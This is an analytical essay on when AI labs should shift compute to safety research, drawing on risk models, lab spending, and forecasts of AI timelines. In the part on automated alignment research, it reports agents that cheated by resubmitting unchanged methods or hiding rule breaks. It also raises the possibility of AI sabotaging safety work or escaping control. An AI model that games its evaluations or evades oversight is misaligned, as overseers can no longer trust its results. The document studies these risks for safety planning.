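Laboratories publish little about how they divide their compute. Gan collects estimates of OpenAI's spending and bounds from the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public:

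| Laboratory and period | Share of compute spending | Uses included |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% | Research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | At least 62% | Everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 73% | Everything except paying customers |

These shares change quickly. OpenAI's share fell by about a third in a year, while the share of Anthropic's compute that served paying customers fell from at most 38 percent to at most 27 percent. Gan holds his starting shares fixed, so his results describe a lab with more stable shares than either company has.

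At Gan's baseline budget, a laboratory that gives capability research more than 64 percent of its compute sacrifices less by taking extra safety compute from research than from customers, however much customers could use. Anthropic's figure is 73 percent, so Gan concludes that its extra safety compute should come from research. But that figure includes free users, internal use and safety work. Tom's Hardware estimates at least 66 percent without free users. Also leaving out safety work, which Mint reports took 6 percent of research compute in one July week, gives about 62 percent. Both estimates are lower bounds, though some of the internal use they count may not be research. These reports therefore put Anthropic close to the 64 percent threshold.

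The same accounts allow a rough estimate of the revenue Anthropic would lose by taking compute from customers. It earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from customers who used at most 27 percent of its compute, or about $100 million a month for each percentage point. Moving 20 points to safety would have cost roughly $2 billion a month and left paying customers with about a quarter of the compute they had been using. The true loss might be smaller, because demand exceeded supply and Anthropic could have raised its prices or turned away the customers who paid least.

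Gan notes that Anthropic keeps compute in research even though customers would buy more. He infers that the company values a percentage point of compute in research above the revenue it would earn from customers. On his research clock, a laboratory with two thirds of its compute in capability research loses between five and six hours of progress if it gives up one point for a month. If the next customer would pay as much as the average one, Anthropic is acting as though those hours are worth more than $100 million. This is the value to the company, which includes the benefit of staying ahead of competitors. Gan argues that a regulator who also counted the risk of catastrophe would take the extra safety compute from research.

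Anthropic has already slowed some of its research for the sake of safety. It disclosed in its IPO filing that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

### How much delay the lead allows

A delay matters more if a rival can use it to overtake. The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that American laboratories were four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones in raw capability, and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from algorithms that American companies discovered or from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger American one.

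Together, the estimates imply that Chinese laboratories would advance at one to two thirds of their normal speed without new American models to learn from. If the same proportion held during an American slowdown, a three-month delay would reduce the American lead by one to two months. If Chinese laboratories kept their normal speed, the delay would reduce the lead by the full three months, which is most of a four-month lead but less than half of an eight-month one.

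Gan turns the year into a deadline by requiring each level of capability to arrive no more than twelve months after its full-speed date. The deadline rarely matters in his results. When the safety technology is known and the assumptions about what happens after the takeoff period are consistent, none of the policies he reports uses more than 5.5 months of delay, even when customers can lose 69 percent of the period's services. These policies reach the limit on lost services before they reach the deadline. But his model represents the rival only as a number, so it leaves out the possibility that the rival responds by spending or stealing more.

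Slowing down could even help the lead, because models can be stolen. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies are far from secure against a determined state, so if they race to build a highly capable model, China could steal it soon afterward. Slowing capability work while quickly improving security might leave the United States further ahead at the capability levels that matter most. A laboratory that uses part of its larger safety share on security would then recover some of the lead it gives up.

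The national lead is relevant to the AI Futures Project's proposals because they apply to every American laboratory at once, so none would fall behind another. For a laboratory that raises its safety share alone, the relevant lead is over its closest competitor, which is probably also American and may be only weeks behind.

Events in 2026 suggest that a small difference in model quality can affect a company's revenue. In the commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, which he considers slow for the company. He links this partly to a period when its models were weaker relative to competitors', including OpenAI's Astra, and notes that some people blame the season. This is weak evidence about the cost of a delay, since several things changed at once and revenue still grew quickly, but it does suggest that customers notice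 within a quarter when another company's models are better.

The filing's account of competition is much starker. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and that it won't slow down alone. Anthropic also says it expects its published measurements, which include how it divides its compute, would shift if companies coordinated on a slower pace. A company may exaggerate the competition when it explains why it can't slow down, but the same delay does put it at less of a disadvantage if its competitors accept one too.

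An estimate of a lead in months should also be dated, because the pace of progress changes. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capabilities index, and in data to late 2025 the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. At that speed, a follower would close a gap of a given number of points in about half the time. The index is also too imprecise to rank close competitors. The confidence interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 158.4, so a laboratory whose model scores a few points higher than a rival's can't be sure it has a lead.

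### When safety work also advances capability

The discussion so far assumes that compute moved to safety research does nothing for capability or sales. According to the AI Futures Project, most research will probably be a mixture of safety and capability work. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it better at research and easier to sell. The laboratory would then regain some of the capability and sales it gave up by moving the compute.

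The AI Futures Project assumes that if laboratories put 25 percent of their compute into safety research, capability would advance as though they had put another 5 percent into capability research. Safety compute would then be a fifth as useful for capability as capability compute, and Gan tests the same ratio. At that ratio, moving 20 percentage points of compute from capability research to safety causes a delay of 2.2 months on his research clock, instead of 3.0. If the 20 points come from serving customers instead, the laboratory finishes about two weeks earlier than if it had never raised its safety share.

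The extent to which safety work also advances capability matters most when cuts to capability research are severe. The AI Futures Project suggests regulations that would leave capability research with only 5 percent of compute, with 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety. With those shares throughout the takeoff period, Gan's clock gives a delay of 15.1 months if safety work does nothing for capability. If safety compute is a fifth as useful for capability as compute spent on capability research, the delay is 10.3 months, which is less than the year China might need to catch up.

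If safety work also speeds up capability, a laboratory gives up less progress by raising its safety share early, but the work brings the danger closer. A laboratory could abuse this overlap by labeling ordinary capability research as safety, meeting its target without doing any more safety work. The AI Futures Project would discourage this by making companies publish the results of the work they count as safety, so that competitors would share any capability gains.

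Leaders who want to know the harm an early date could do should measure how much their safety work also advances capability before they measure how productive their safety research is. Gan considers 13 versions of how safety research might work, and compares the constant split of compute a laboratory would choose without knowing which version is true with the split it would choose if it knew. In his main case, not knowing raises the probability of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points. Learning in advance whether safety work advances capability would eliminate that increase, while learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. The overlap with capability matters more because it changes how much safety work the laboratory can take on.

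### The cost of a month too early

Suppose the laboratory raises its safety share a month too early, takes all 20 points from capability research, and the extra safety work does nothing for capability. For that month its research runs at √(30/50), or 77 percent, of the normal pace, so it ends the month about a week behind. If this is the first month of the takeoff period, the growth of compute shrinks the delay to two and a half days by the time the laboratory finishes, but if it is the last month, the delay stays at six and a half days.

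If a laboratory raises its safety share a year too early, at the start of the takeoff period, it ends that year 2.1 months behind and finishes 1.3 months late. The 2.1-month delay is the figure to compare with the laboratory's lead, because a rival could overtake it before the end. That delay is roughly a quarter to a half of the four-to-eight-month lead that the AI Futures Project estimates for the United States. Gan's model begins at Automated Coder, so these figures apply to earlier dates only if research then responds to compute in the same way.

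If the 20 points come from customers' share of compute, capability stays on schedule. Customers lose about a quarter of the month's service value on Gan's square-root scale, and a company with Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 loses up to $2 billion in revenue. In Gan's model, the discounted value of a fixed customer share grows by 5.5 percent a month from compute growth alone, so a month of service at the same share is worth almost twice as much a year later.

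The formula for the best date assumes a constant cost, a, for each month too early. On these figures, this cost rises over time whichever source the laboratory uses, so an unnecessary month costs less in the near future than a year later. That favors an earlier date than the formula would give with a constant cost based on the later months.

Losing a week of progress should matter more to a laboratory when its competitors are close. A laboratory with a six-month lead can lose a week and stay ahead, but one with a one-week lead can't. The second laboratory therefore has a reason to take the compute from customers, even where Gan's threshold favors taking it from capability research.

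## What does raising it too late cost, and when does waiting pay?

The value of a month of safety research depends on when a laboratory does it. The philosopher Toby Ord gave five reasons for this in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. Four of them favor early work and one favors late work.

Ord calls the first reason serial depth, meaning that some work has to happen in order. A team that wants to stop a model from deceiving its users needs a test for deception, then a model that fails the test, then a fix, then evidence that the fix still works after further training. Even ten thousand agents can't do the fourth step while the first is unfinished, so a laboratory that starts late may run out of time however much compute it has. Ord was least sure of this reason because the business examples he knew of involved a couple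 of years at most, but even that much time would matter in an 18-month takeoff period.

Course setting means changing direction, which helps more the earlier it happens. If a laboratory is training its models to pass a test that doesn't measure the danger, it's better to find out in the first month. Self-improvement covers lasting gains that need little upkeep, such as a reliable system for checking agents' experiments. Growth means using labor now to have more of it later, for example by training reviewers who then train others. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work.

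The reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to know what it will look like. A team might spend a year learning how one type of model works internally, only for the laboratory to switch to another. Had the team waited, it would have known which type to study and had better tools. Ord found it plausible that specific research done when he was writing was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or course setting was worth ten times as much then as later.

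Ord was writing when surveyed experts gave medians of 2040 to 2050 for roughly human-level AI. He recommended leaving most specific research for later decades, but made an exception for early research that shows which risks are real. Waiting decades doesn't suit a laboratory that expects a dangerous capability within three years. His distinction still matters, though, because the safety share covers several kinds of work with different best dates. Hiring reviewers and building tests should come early, while work on the details of one model can wait until the model exists.

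### The value of a month

Ord compared these effects in words and suggested that someone try a quantitative model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* does this for a laboratory that stops its capability work for a month during the takeoff period and continues its safety research. The month saves

mA − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained, A is the hazard still ahead and w is the hazard of standing still. The last term is there because the laboratory's existing model could cause a catastrophe while everyone waits. All of this is in units of cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards. A cumulative hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).

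At the start of Gan's scenario, A is 1.386, corresponding to the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A month of research at the usual safety share gives an m of 0.086, enough to lower every later hazard by 8.3 percent. The product of A and m is 0.119. Pausing for that month adds only 0.002, because the first model is not very dangerous, so the net reduction is 0.117. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent.

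The saving shrinks as the models improve. By Gan's formulas, it is 0.088 at month 12 and 0.039 at month 15, and it turns negative at month 15.9. About two thirds of the hazard is still to come then, so new knowledge would still be useful, but the hazard of standing still has grown about 35-fold since the start. Capability rises through the upper half of its range in the last three months of the scenario, when three quarters of the hazard occurs.

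If the laboratory moves its capability compute to safety research during the pause, it learns 2.16 times as fast. The first month is then worth 0.255, but pausing becomes harmful at month 16.7, less than a month later than it would without the move.

Nobody has measured m. Gan fitted it to the AI Futures Project's example, so the figure of 0.117 is that group's judgments expressed in another unit. The decline in value over time is more robust, since it requires only that models become more dangerous as they improve and that safety research doesn't become much more productive.

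### The cost of a month too late

A laboratory can raise its safety share without pausing. Suppose it raises the share from 5 to 25 percent of all compute and takes the extra 20 points from the compute that serves customers, so that capability stays on schedule. The table applies Gan's equations to this laboratory. One column keeps his 75 percent risk at full speed. The other scales the hazard down so that this risk is 10 percent, the upper end of the medians he cites from surveys of AI researchers.

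| Months from Automated Coder to the rise | Probability of catastrophe, high-risk case | Probability of catastrophe, low-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 4.6% |
| 6 | 57% | 6.2% |
| 12 | 67% | 8.2% |
| 15 | 72% | 9.2% |
| No rise | 75% | 10% |

Over the first year, each month of delay adds an average of 1.8 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe in the high-risk case and 0.3 points in the low-risk case. In the high-risk case, the monthly increase hardly changes, so the linear penalty for delay in the formula for the best date is a fair approximation. The increase shrinks toward the end only because the laboratory has already lost most of the benefit.

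These figures can replace the invented one percentage point a month in the earlier cost ratio calculation. If the leaders would still accept 900 times the harm of acting one month early to prevent a certain catastrophe, a month too late is about 16 times as bad as a month too early in the high-risk case and 2.7 times as bad in the low-risk case. The critical ratios are then 6 percent and 27 percent. In the worked example with the narrower forecast, the share should rise in month 9.9 in the high-risk case and month 18.5 in the low-risk case, so a very large disagreement about the danger changes the date by less than nine months.

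### Why a late surge can't catch up

A laboratory might plan to wait and then make up for lost time with a much larger effort. In Gan's model this works badly, because only half of safety learning depends on the safety share, and that half grows with its square root. Raising the share from 5 to 100 percent multiplies it by 20, but multiplies learning by only

0.5 + 0.5 × √20 = 2.74.

At the usual share, the laboratory needs about eight months of research to halve the hazard. With all its compute on safety research, it needs 2.9 months, so a surge in the last three months of the takeoff period could achieve about one halving. The laboratories need 5.8 halvings to bring the final model under the scenario's risk ceiling of about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. That takes at least 17.2 months, even if all compute goes to safety research from the first day. A laboratory that kept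 its safety share at 5 percent until month 15 and then stopped all other work would need almost another year.

A laboratory that didn't want to stop capability research could cut off every customer at month 15 and give half of all compute to safety research. Under Gan's equations, the probability of catastrophe would then be 70 percent, compared with 46 percent if the laboratory had raised safety research's share of compute to 25 percent at the start. Total compute has grown so much by month 15 that the late surge uses about three quarters as much compute as the early rise, but it reduces risk by only about a sixth as much.

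The result depends heavily on the square root, which is an assumption. If learning were proportional to the safety share, raising the share twentyfold would let the laboratory halve the hazard in under two weeks. Serial depth and the shortage of people to review the agents' work are reasons to expect something closer to Gan's curve. A laboratory could test this by giving two similar safety projects very different amounts of compute and comparing how fast they progress.

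### When waiting pays

Gan also tests the case for waiting, which is that stronger models may make safety research more productive and that findings about early models may not carry over to later ones. He compares start dates for a twelve-month pause in which the laboratory moves its capability compute to safety research, then resumes its original path exactly a year late. The table shows how much a pause at each start date lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent.

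| Productivity of safety research by the end of the takeoff period | Early knowledge that still protects the final model | Best month to start | Fall if the pause starts at month 0 | Fall at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

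Tripled productivity alone doesn't justify waiting, because a year of intensive research at the start already removes 89 percent of the later hazard, leaving little for more productive research to improve. If half the knowledge fades, the same year removes only about 67 percent of the final model's hazard, so the laboratory gains more from doing the research later, when it is more productive. Fading alone moves the best start by two months, for a gain of only 0.03 points. Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when both conditions hold, and even then it gains 3.1 points.

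The opposite mistake does more harm. Suppose a laboratory waits until month 9.2, but productivity stays the same and all the early knowledge carries over. By Gan's formula, the pause then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 51.3 percentage points, 8.9 fewer than an immediate pause would have. A laboratory choosing between these two dates should wait only if it thinks the scenario in the last row of the table is nearly three times as likely as the one in the first.

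Waiting looks better if the takeoff period lasts 36 months. The best start then moves to month 21.3 with fading alone, and to month 26.1 with fading and tripled productivity. In the second case, waiting gains 6.2 points. By Gan's formulas, capability rises through only about a fifth of its range in the first two years. Less than a tenth of the hazard falls in that time, so a laboratory that waits gives up little protection.

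The comparison also leaves out one argument for waiting, which is that learning may speed up as compute grows. Gan's main case assumes that learning depends on the safety share, so a laboratory learns no faster when its total compute doubles. If the half of learning that needs compute instead grew with the square root of the amount of safety compute, a laboratory with a constant share would learn 1.5 times as fast a year into the takeoff period as at the start. This assumption is more plausible now that people no longer do all the research and some of it is done by agents running on chips.

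### Bostrom's case for speed and a short pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the most productive safety research happens even later. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues for moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He considers only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he expects a successful superintelligence to cure aging and disease, so every year of delay means more deaths.

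His simplest timing model weighs those deaths against the risk of a catastrophic launch. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens now, and r the continuous yearly rate at which safety work reduces it. Let d₀ and d₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, which Bostrom sets at 2.5 percent and 0.07 percent. The wait that maximizes expected years of life is

(1/r) × ln[p(d₀ + r)/(d₀ − d₁)],

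or zero if this is negative. With a 50 percent initial risk, the best wait is 1.7 years if safety work removes 90 percent of the risk each year, 3.9 years if it removes half, and 9.4 years if it removes a tenth. If safety work removes only 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because people would die waiting for very little. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work is slow but still useful.

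A later version of Bostrom's model adds an argument about timing. Once AGI exists, researchers can test the real system instead of only its weaker predecessors, and can use it to help with safety research. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall". He assumes safety progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that. Under many of his assumptions, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and in several scenarios it is worth speeding up earlier development to reach the windfall sooner.

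Bostrom and Gan disagree mainly about when the danger occurs. In Bostrom's model the AI catastrophe happens at launch, so a laboratory can study a finished AGI beforehand without adding to that risk. In Gan's model each month with a dangerous model adds risk, as does each step toward a stronger one. If a model could escape its developers' control during testing, a laboratory that saves its main safety effort for the end will be doing that work in the most dangerous months. Bostrom partly accepts this, noting that near-AGI systems could make the world more dangerous, which would shorten the best pause.

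His preference for speed also depends on counting only people alive today. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would accept a longer delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, and he leaves that perspective for later work. The safety windfall doesn't depend on whose interests count, but its rates of progress are his assumptions.

Bostrom's argument supports keeping some of a laboratory's time and compute in reserve for after the capability arrives. A laboratory acting alone can pause only while its lead lasts, which he puts at a few months. He also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may dismiss it as pointless and be less willing to pause when it would help. A laboratory that raises its safety share years before any danger appears could lose its staff's support in the same way. Gan's months of delay don't include this risk of acting early.

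### Will AI do the safety work in time?

The case for waiting is much weaker if AI systems become good at safety research only after they have become dangerous. Capability research may speed up first, partly because its results are easier to measure. Researchers can measure how much a new method cuts training costs, but they have no similar measure for a theory of why a model is trustworthy. Companies also have more to gain commercially from better models than from safety research, and an AI with hidden aims would have more reason to sabotage safety research than capability research. On the other hand, experiments on training very large models need huge amounts of compute, which using more AI systems as researchers wouldn't provide. Many safety experiments are small enough to avoid that limit.

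Carlsmith's key milestone is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He expects that any AI able to take control from people could also do this research, so a laboratory would probably have the necessary ability for at least some time before losing control. The laboratory could still fail to use that ability, because the AI might secretly work against its developers or the laboratory might neglect the tedious work of adapting it to the task. Alignment is also a young field, with few good examples to train on and few experts to give feedback.

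Carlsmith focuses most on evaluation, because a laboratory can't safely automate research it can't check. He is optimistic about empirical alignment research, which people can evaluate like ordinary science, and less optimistic about conceptual research, which they can evaluate only by thinking about it. His plan is to automate the empirical part first and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest. The second stage can't begin until the first has produced something trustworthy.

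Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether AI could help alignment researchers as much as it helps develop its own successors. Anthropic reports that AI agents had outperformed human researchers in an earlier experiment on training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. A larger experiment from August 2026 gives the best evidence so far on safety work that people can score.

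In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers) and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, sent it to a separate system for scoring, and then tried again. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability on three tests, and kept one safety test for each problem hidden from the agents.

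Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the score on the hidden test. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while the human proposals averaged 20 percent. But the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which biases it upward. The researchers also couldn't test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

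The cost difference matters more for setting the date. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips for training, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one human researcher's time. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. So for problems with good tests, a laboratory can turn compute into useful safety work within days.

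The agents also did well on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5, the weaker of the two models, spent 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. It closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released version. These percentages cover only the ten failures, and Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive training on other tasks.

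Rapid improvement in automated researchers would support one of Gan's two reasons for waiting, that productivity rises. The other is that early knowledge loses its value, but methods that still work on a model 4.7 times as large suggest that some of it carries over. The takeoff period involves a far greater change, however. If productivity rises but knowledge lasts, Gan's comparison favors starting immediately.

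The experiment deliberately covered problems that are easy to measure. Even there, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 records of the agents' work, or 2.4 percent. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, and others hid that they had broken a rule. The monitor was also Opus 4.8, and Anthropic warns that it might miss cheating by future models that reveal less in their written reasoning.

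When problems lack good tests, mistakes may go unnoticed even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many such problems, and that automated work on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents spot. The laboratory would then be confident in an unsafe model. A late surge makes this more likely because it produces the most research when people have the least time to check it.

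It makes sense for a laboratory with a date in its plan to build the tests first. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the results. Until the tests exist, raising the safety share mostly adds agents that have no reliable target. A laboratory that expects its agents to do most of the safety work in 2028 should be paying people to write and check those tests in 2027.

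## How wide are the forecasts, and how far do they move?

The rule for choosing the best date requires a full probability distribution, because leaders who fear being late more than being early count back from an early percentile of the forecast. Most forecasters publish only a median, and they don't all forecast the same event.

Members of the AI Futures Project publish separate forecasts. Each runs the same model with their own inputs, then adjusts the result by judgment. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gives median dates for Automated Coder of mid-2028 from Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 from Eli Lifland. They define Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's newest forecasts, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), are slightly earlier. That update also includes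 a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, who gives Automated Coder a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. With his inputs, the model produced 70 and nearly 90 percent, which he thought too confident.

On Metaculus, a website that combines its members' predictions, the median forecast in late July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). Each question depends on a fixed list of tests. The first list includes a form of Turing test and an old Atari game, and the second includes a robotics task.

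In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median forecast was an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree such AI exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

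The largest sample comes from the research group AI Impacts, which surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast was that unaided machines had a 10 percent chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047.

*Broad Timelines*, an early 2026 Forethought essay by Toby Ord, gives both ends of the range for two individual forecasts. Kokotajlo's forecast, from January, is for AI that matches top experts, the milestone that ends the takeoff period. Ord's own is for "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

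| Forecaster and date | Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | – | Mid-2028 | – |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | – | Mid-2030 | – |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | – | August 2028 | – |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | – | October 2032 | – |
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | AI that matches top experts | 2027 | December 2030 | After 2050 |
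| Ord, early 2026 | Transformative AI | About 2029 | 2038 | About 2126 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2027 | 2047 | – |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | – | 2050 | – |

### Where the spread comes from

The 2026 medians run from 2028 to 2050. They are for different events, but a stricter definition explains only between one and four years of the 22-year gap, or less than a fifth. This estimate comes from how much later the same people expect a harder event. On Metaculus, the harder question adds a little over four years. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their medians for AI that matches top experts about 18 months earlier, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033. Those dates are one year after Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder and three years after Lifland's.

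Most of the remaining gap between the forecasts comes from disagreement among forecasters. The AI Futures Project's harder milestone is about as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. Yet Lifland, the more cautious of the two forecasters, expects that milestone about 17 years earlier than the Institute's median expert expects AGI.

The medians also depend on different assumptions. The Institute's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80 percent chance. The panel's figures therefore imply only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance reaches 50 percent some time after that. The AI Futures Project's newest forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so a laboratory that expects governments to slow it down should move those dates later.

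The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than definitions do. AI Impacts asked some of the researchers it surveyed when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. Their median was 2116, 69 years later than the median for every task, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The survey asked what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes the later event as also requiring economic deployment. The researchers' answers were probably inconsistent, which makes both medians a weak basis for a plan.

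Each forecaster's own uncertainty is the largest source of spread. Kokotajlo's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is at least 23 years wide, while his median in January was only four years before Lifland's. Finding out which of them has the better median would therefore remove little of the uncertainty. The ranges for superintelligence are wider still. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives them as 2027 to 2195 for Kokotajlo and 2028 to 2165 for Lifland.

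Better data may not settle the disagreements either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, who has argued that advanced AI is decades away. They differ crucially in how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress toward human-level AI, so next year's scores could match both men's predictions without narrowing their disagreement.

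The 10th percentiles of the three forecasts in the table (2027, 2027 and about 2029) are much closer together than the medians (2030, 2047 and 2038). If a laboratory needs 12 months to prepare and considers a month late nine times as bad as a month early, it should raise its safety share between 2026 and 2028, whichever forecast it uses. If it considers them equally bad, the date could fall anywhere from 2029 to 2046. The comparison is rough because the forecasts are for different events, and because the researchers made their forecast in 2023 and part of the early period it covered has since passed without an arrival. Still, leaders who think being late is much worse than being early have less need to decide which forecaster is right.

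### How far the forecasts move

The medians also change from one update to the next. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's medians for AGI since 2018 and Lifland's since 2021. They take AGI to mean AI that matches top experts. The table shows some of these changes alongside revisions to the other forecasts.

| Forecast | Old median | New median | Change | Time between the two |
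|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years later | 9 months, to January 2026 |
| Lifland, AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years later | 9 months, to January 2026 |
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | About 18 months earlier | 3 months, to April 2026 |
| Lifland, Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | About 18 months earlier | 3 months, to April 2026 |
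| Metaculus, weakly general AI | April 2027 | August 2028 | 16 months later | Under a year, to July 2026 |
| AI researchers, every task | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier | 1 year, to 2023 |

Each of these changes is longer than a 12-month preparation time. Suppose a laboratory had counted back 12 months from Kokotajlo's median for AGI. In April 2025 it would have planned to raise its safety share in mid-2027. In January 2026 it would have moved the rise to December 2029, and three months later back to mid-2028. A laboratory that followed Metaculus's question on weakly general AI instead would have postponed its plans over roughly the same period.

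An 18-month revision is small for a forecaster whose range is more than 20 years wide, so these changes don't show carelessness. But a laboratory has to prepare within a much shorter period than the forecast covers.

Forecast revisions should get smaller, in months, as the forecast date approaches. Counted from January 2026, the April revision cut Kokotajlo's expected wait for Automated Coder by about a third. The same cut would reduce a laboratory's expected wait from 24 months to 16. If the laboratory had planned to increase safety effort 12 months before the capability arrived, the increase would then be due in four months instead of 12. The same proportional cut takes fewer months off an early percentile than off the median, so a date based on an early percentile should also be more stable.

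A forecast's median can move later just because time passes and the capability hasn't arrived. In the invented forecast from the end of 2026, the median is the end of June 2028. If 2027 passes without the capability arriving and the forecaster learns nothing else, she spreads the 25 percent she had placed on that year over later dates, in proportion to the probability each already had. Her median moves five months, to the end of November 2028. A laboratory that keeps counting back from the median would postpone its rise in safety effort each time this happened.

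### What drives the revisions

The April revision came mostly from measurements of how long a task AI can complete. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, calls this the time horizon and measures it by how long human professionals take on tasks that a model completes with a given success rate, such as 50 or 80 percent. The AI Futures Project extrapolates the horizon to the length it thinks Automated Coder requires.

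If the horizon doubles every d months, is now h hours and has to reach H hours, the wait is

d × log₂(H/h) months.

In January Kokotajlo used a doubling time of 5.5 months and required a horizon of three years at an 80 percent success rate. In April he reduced these to 4 months and one year because METR's updated measurements showed a faster trend, newly tested models had kept up the fast growth seen since 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland reduced his doubling time to 4.5 months.

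From an invented starting point of one hour, reaching three years of work (about 6,000 hours) takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. The faster doubling time cuts this to 50 months, and adding the lower requirement cuts it to 44. In this example, each half-month change in the assumed doubling time moves the arrival by about six months. The group's full model also lets the pace of progress change, so its dates don't follow this formula exactly.

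The AI Futures Project doubts that anyone knows which time horizon corresponds to Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Its newest update gives more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that the doubling time is 5 months and that Automated Coder requires an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months.

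The weakest input is today's uplift. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who found AI useful were less likely to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated 4 on average, which the AI Futures Project thinks is probably too high. The waits below use Kokotajlo's other numbers.

| Coding uplift today | Months to Automated Coder |
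|---|---|
| 1.04 (low end of METR's study) | 44 |
| 1.2 (high end of METR's study) | 33 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 21 |
| 4 (Anthropic's employees) | 13 |

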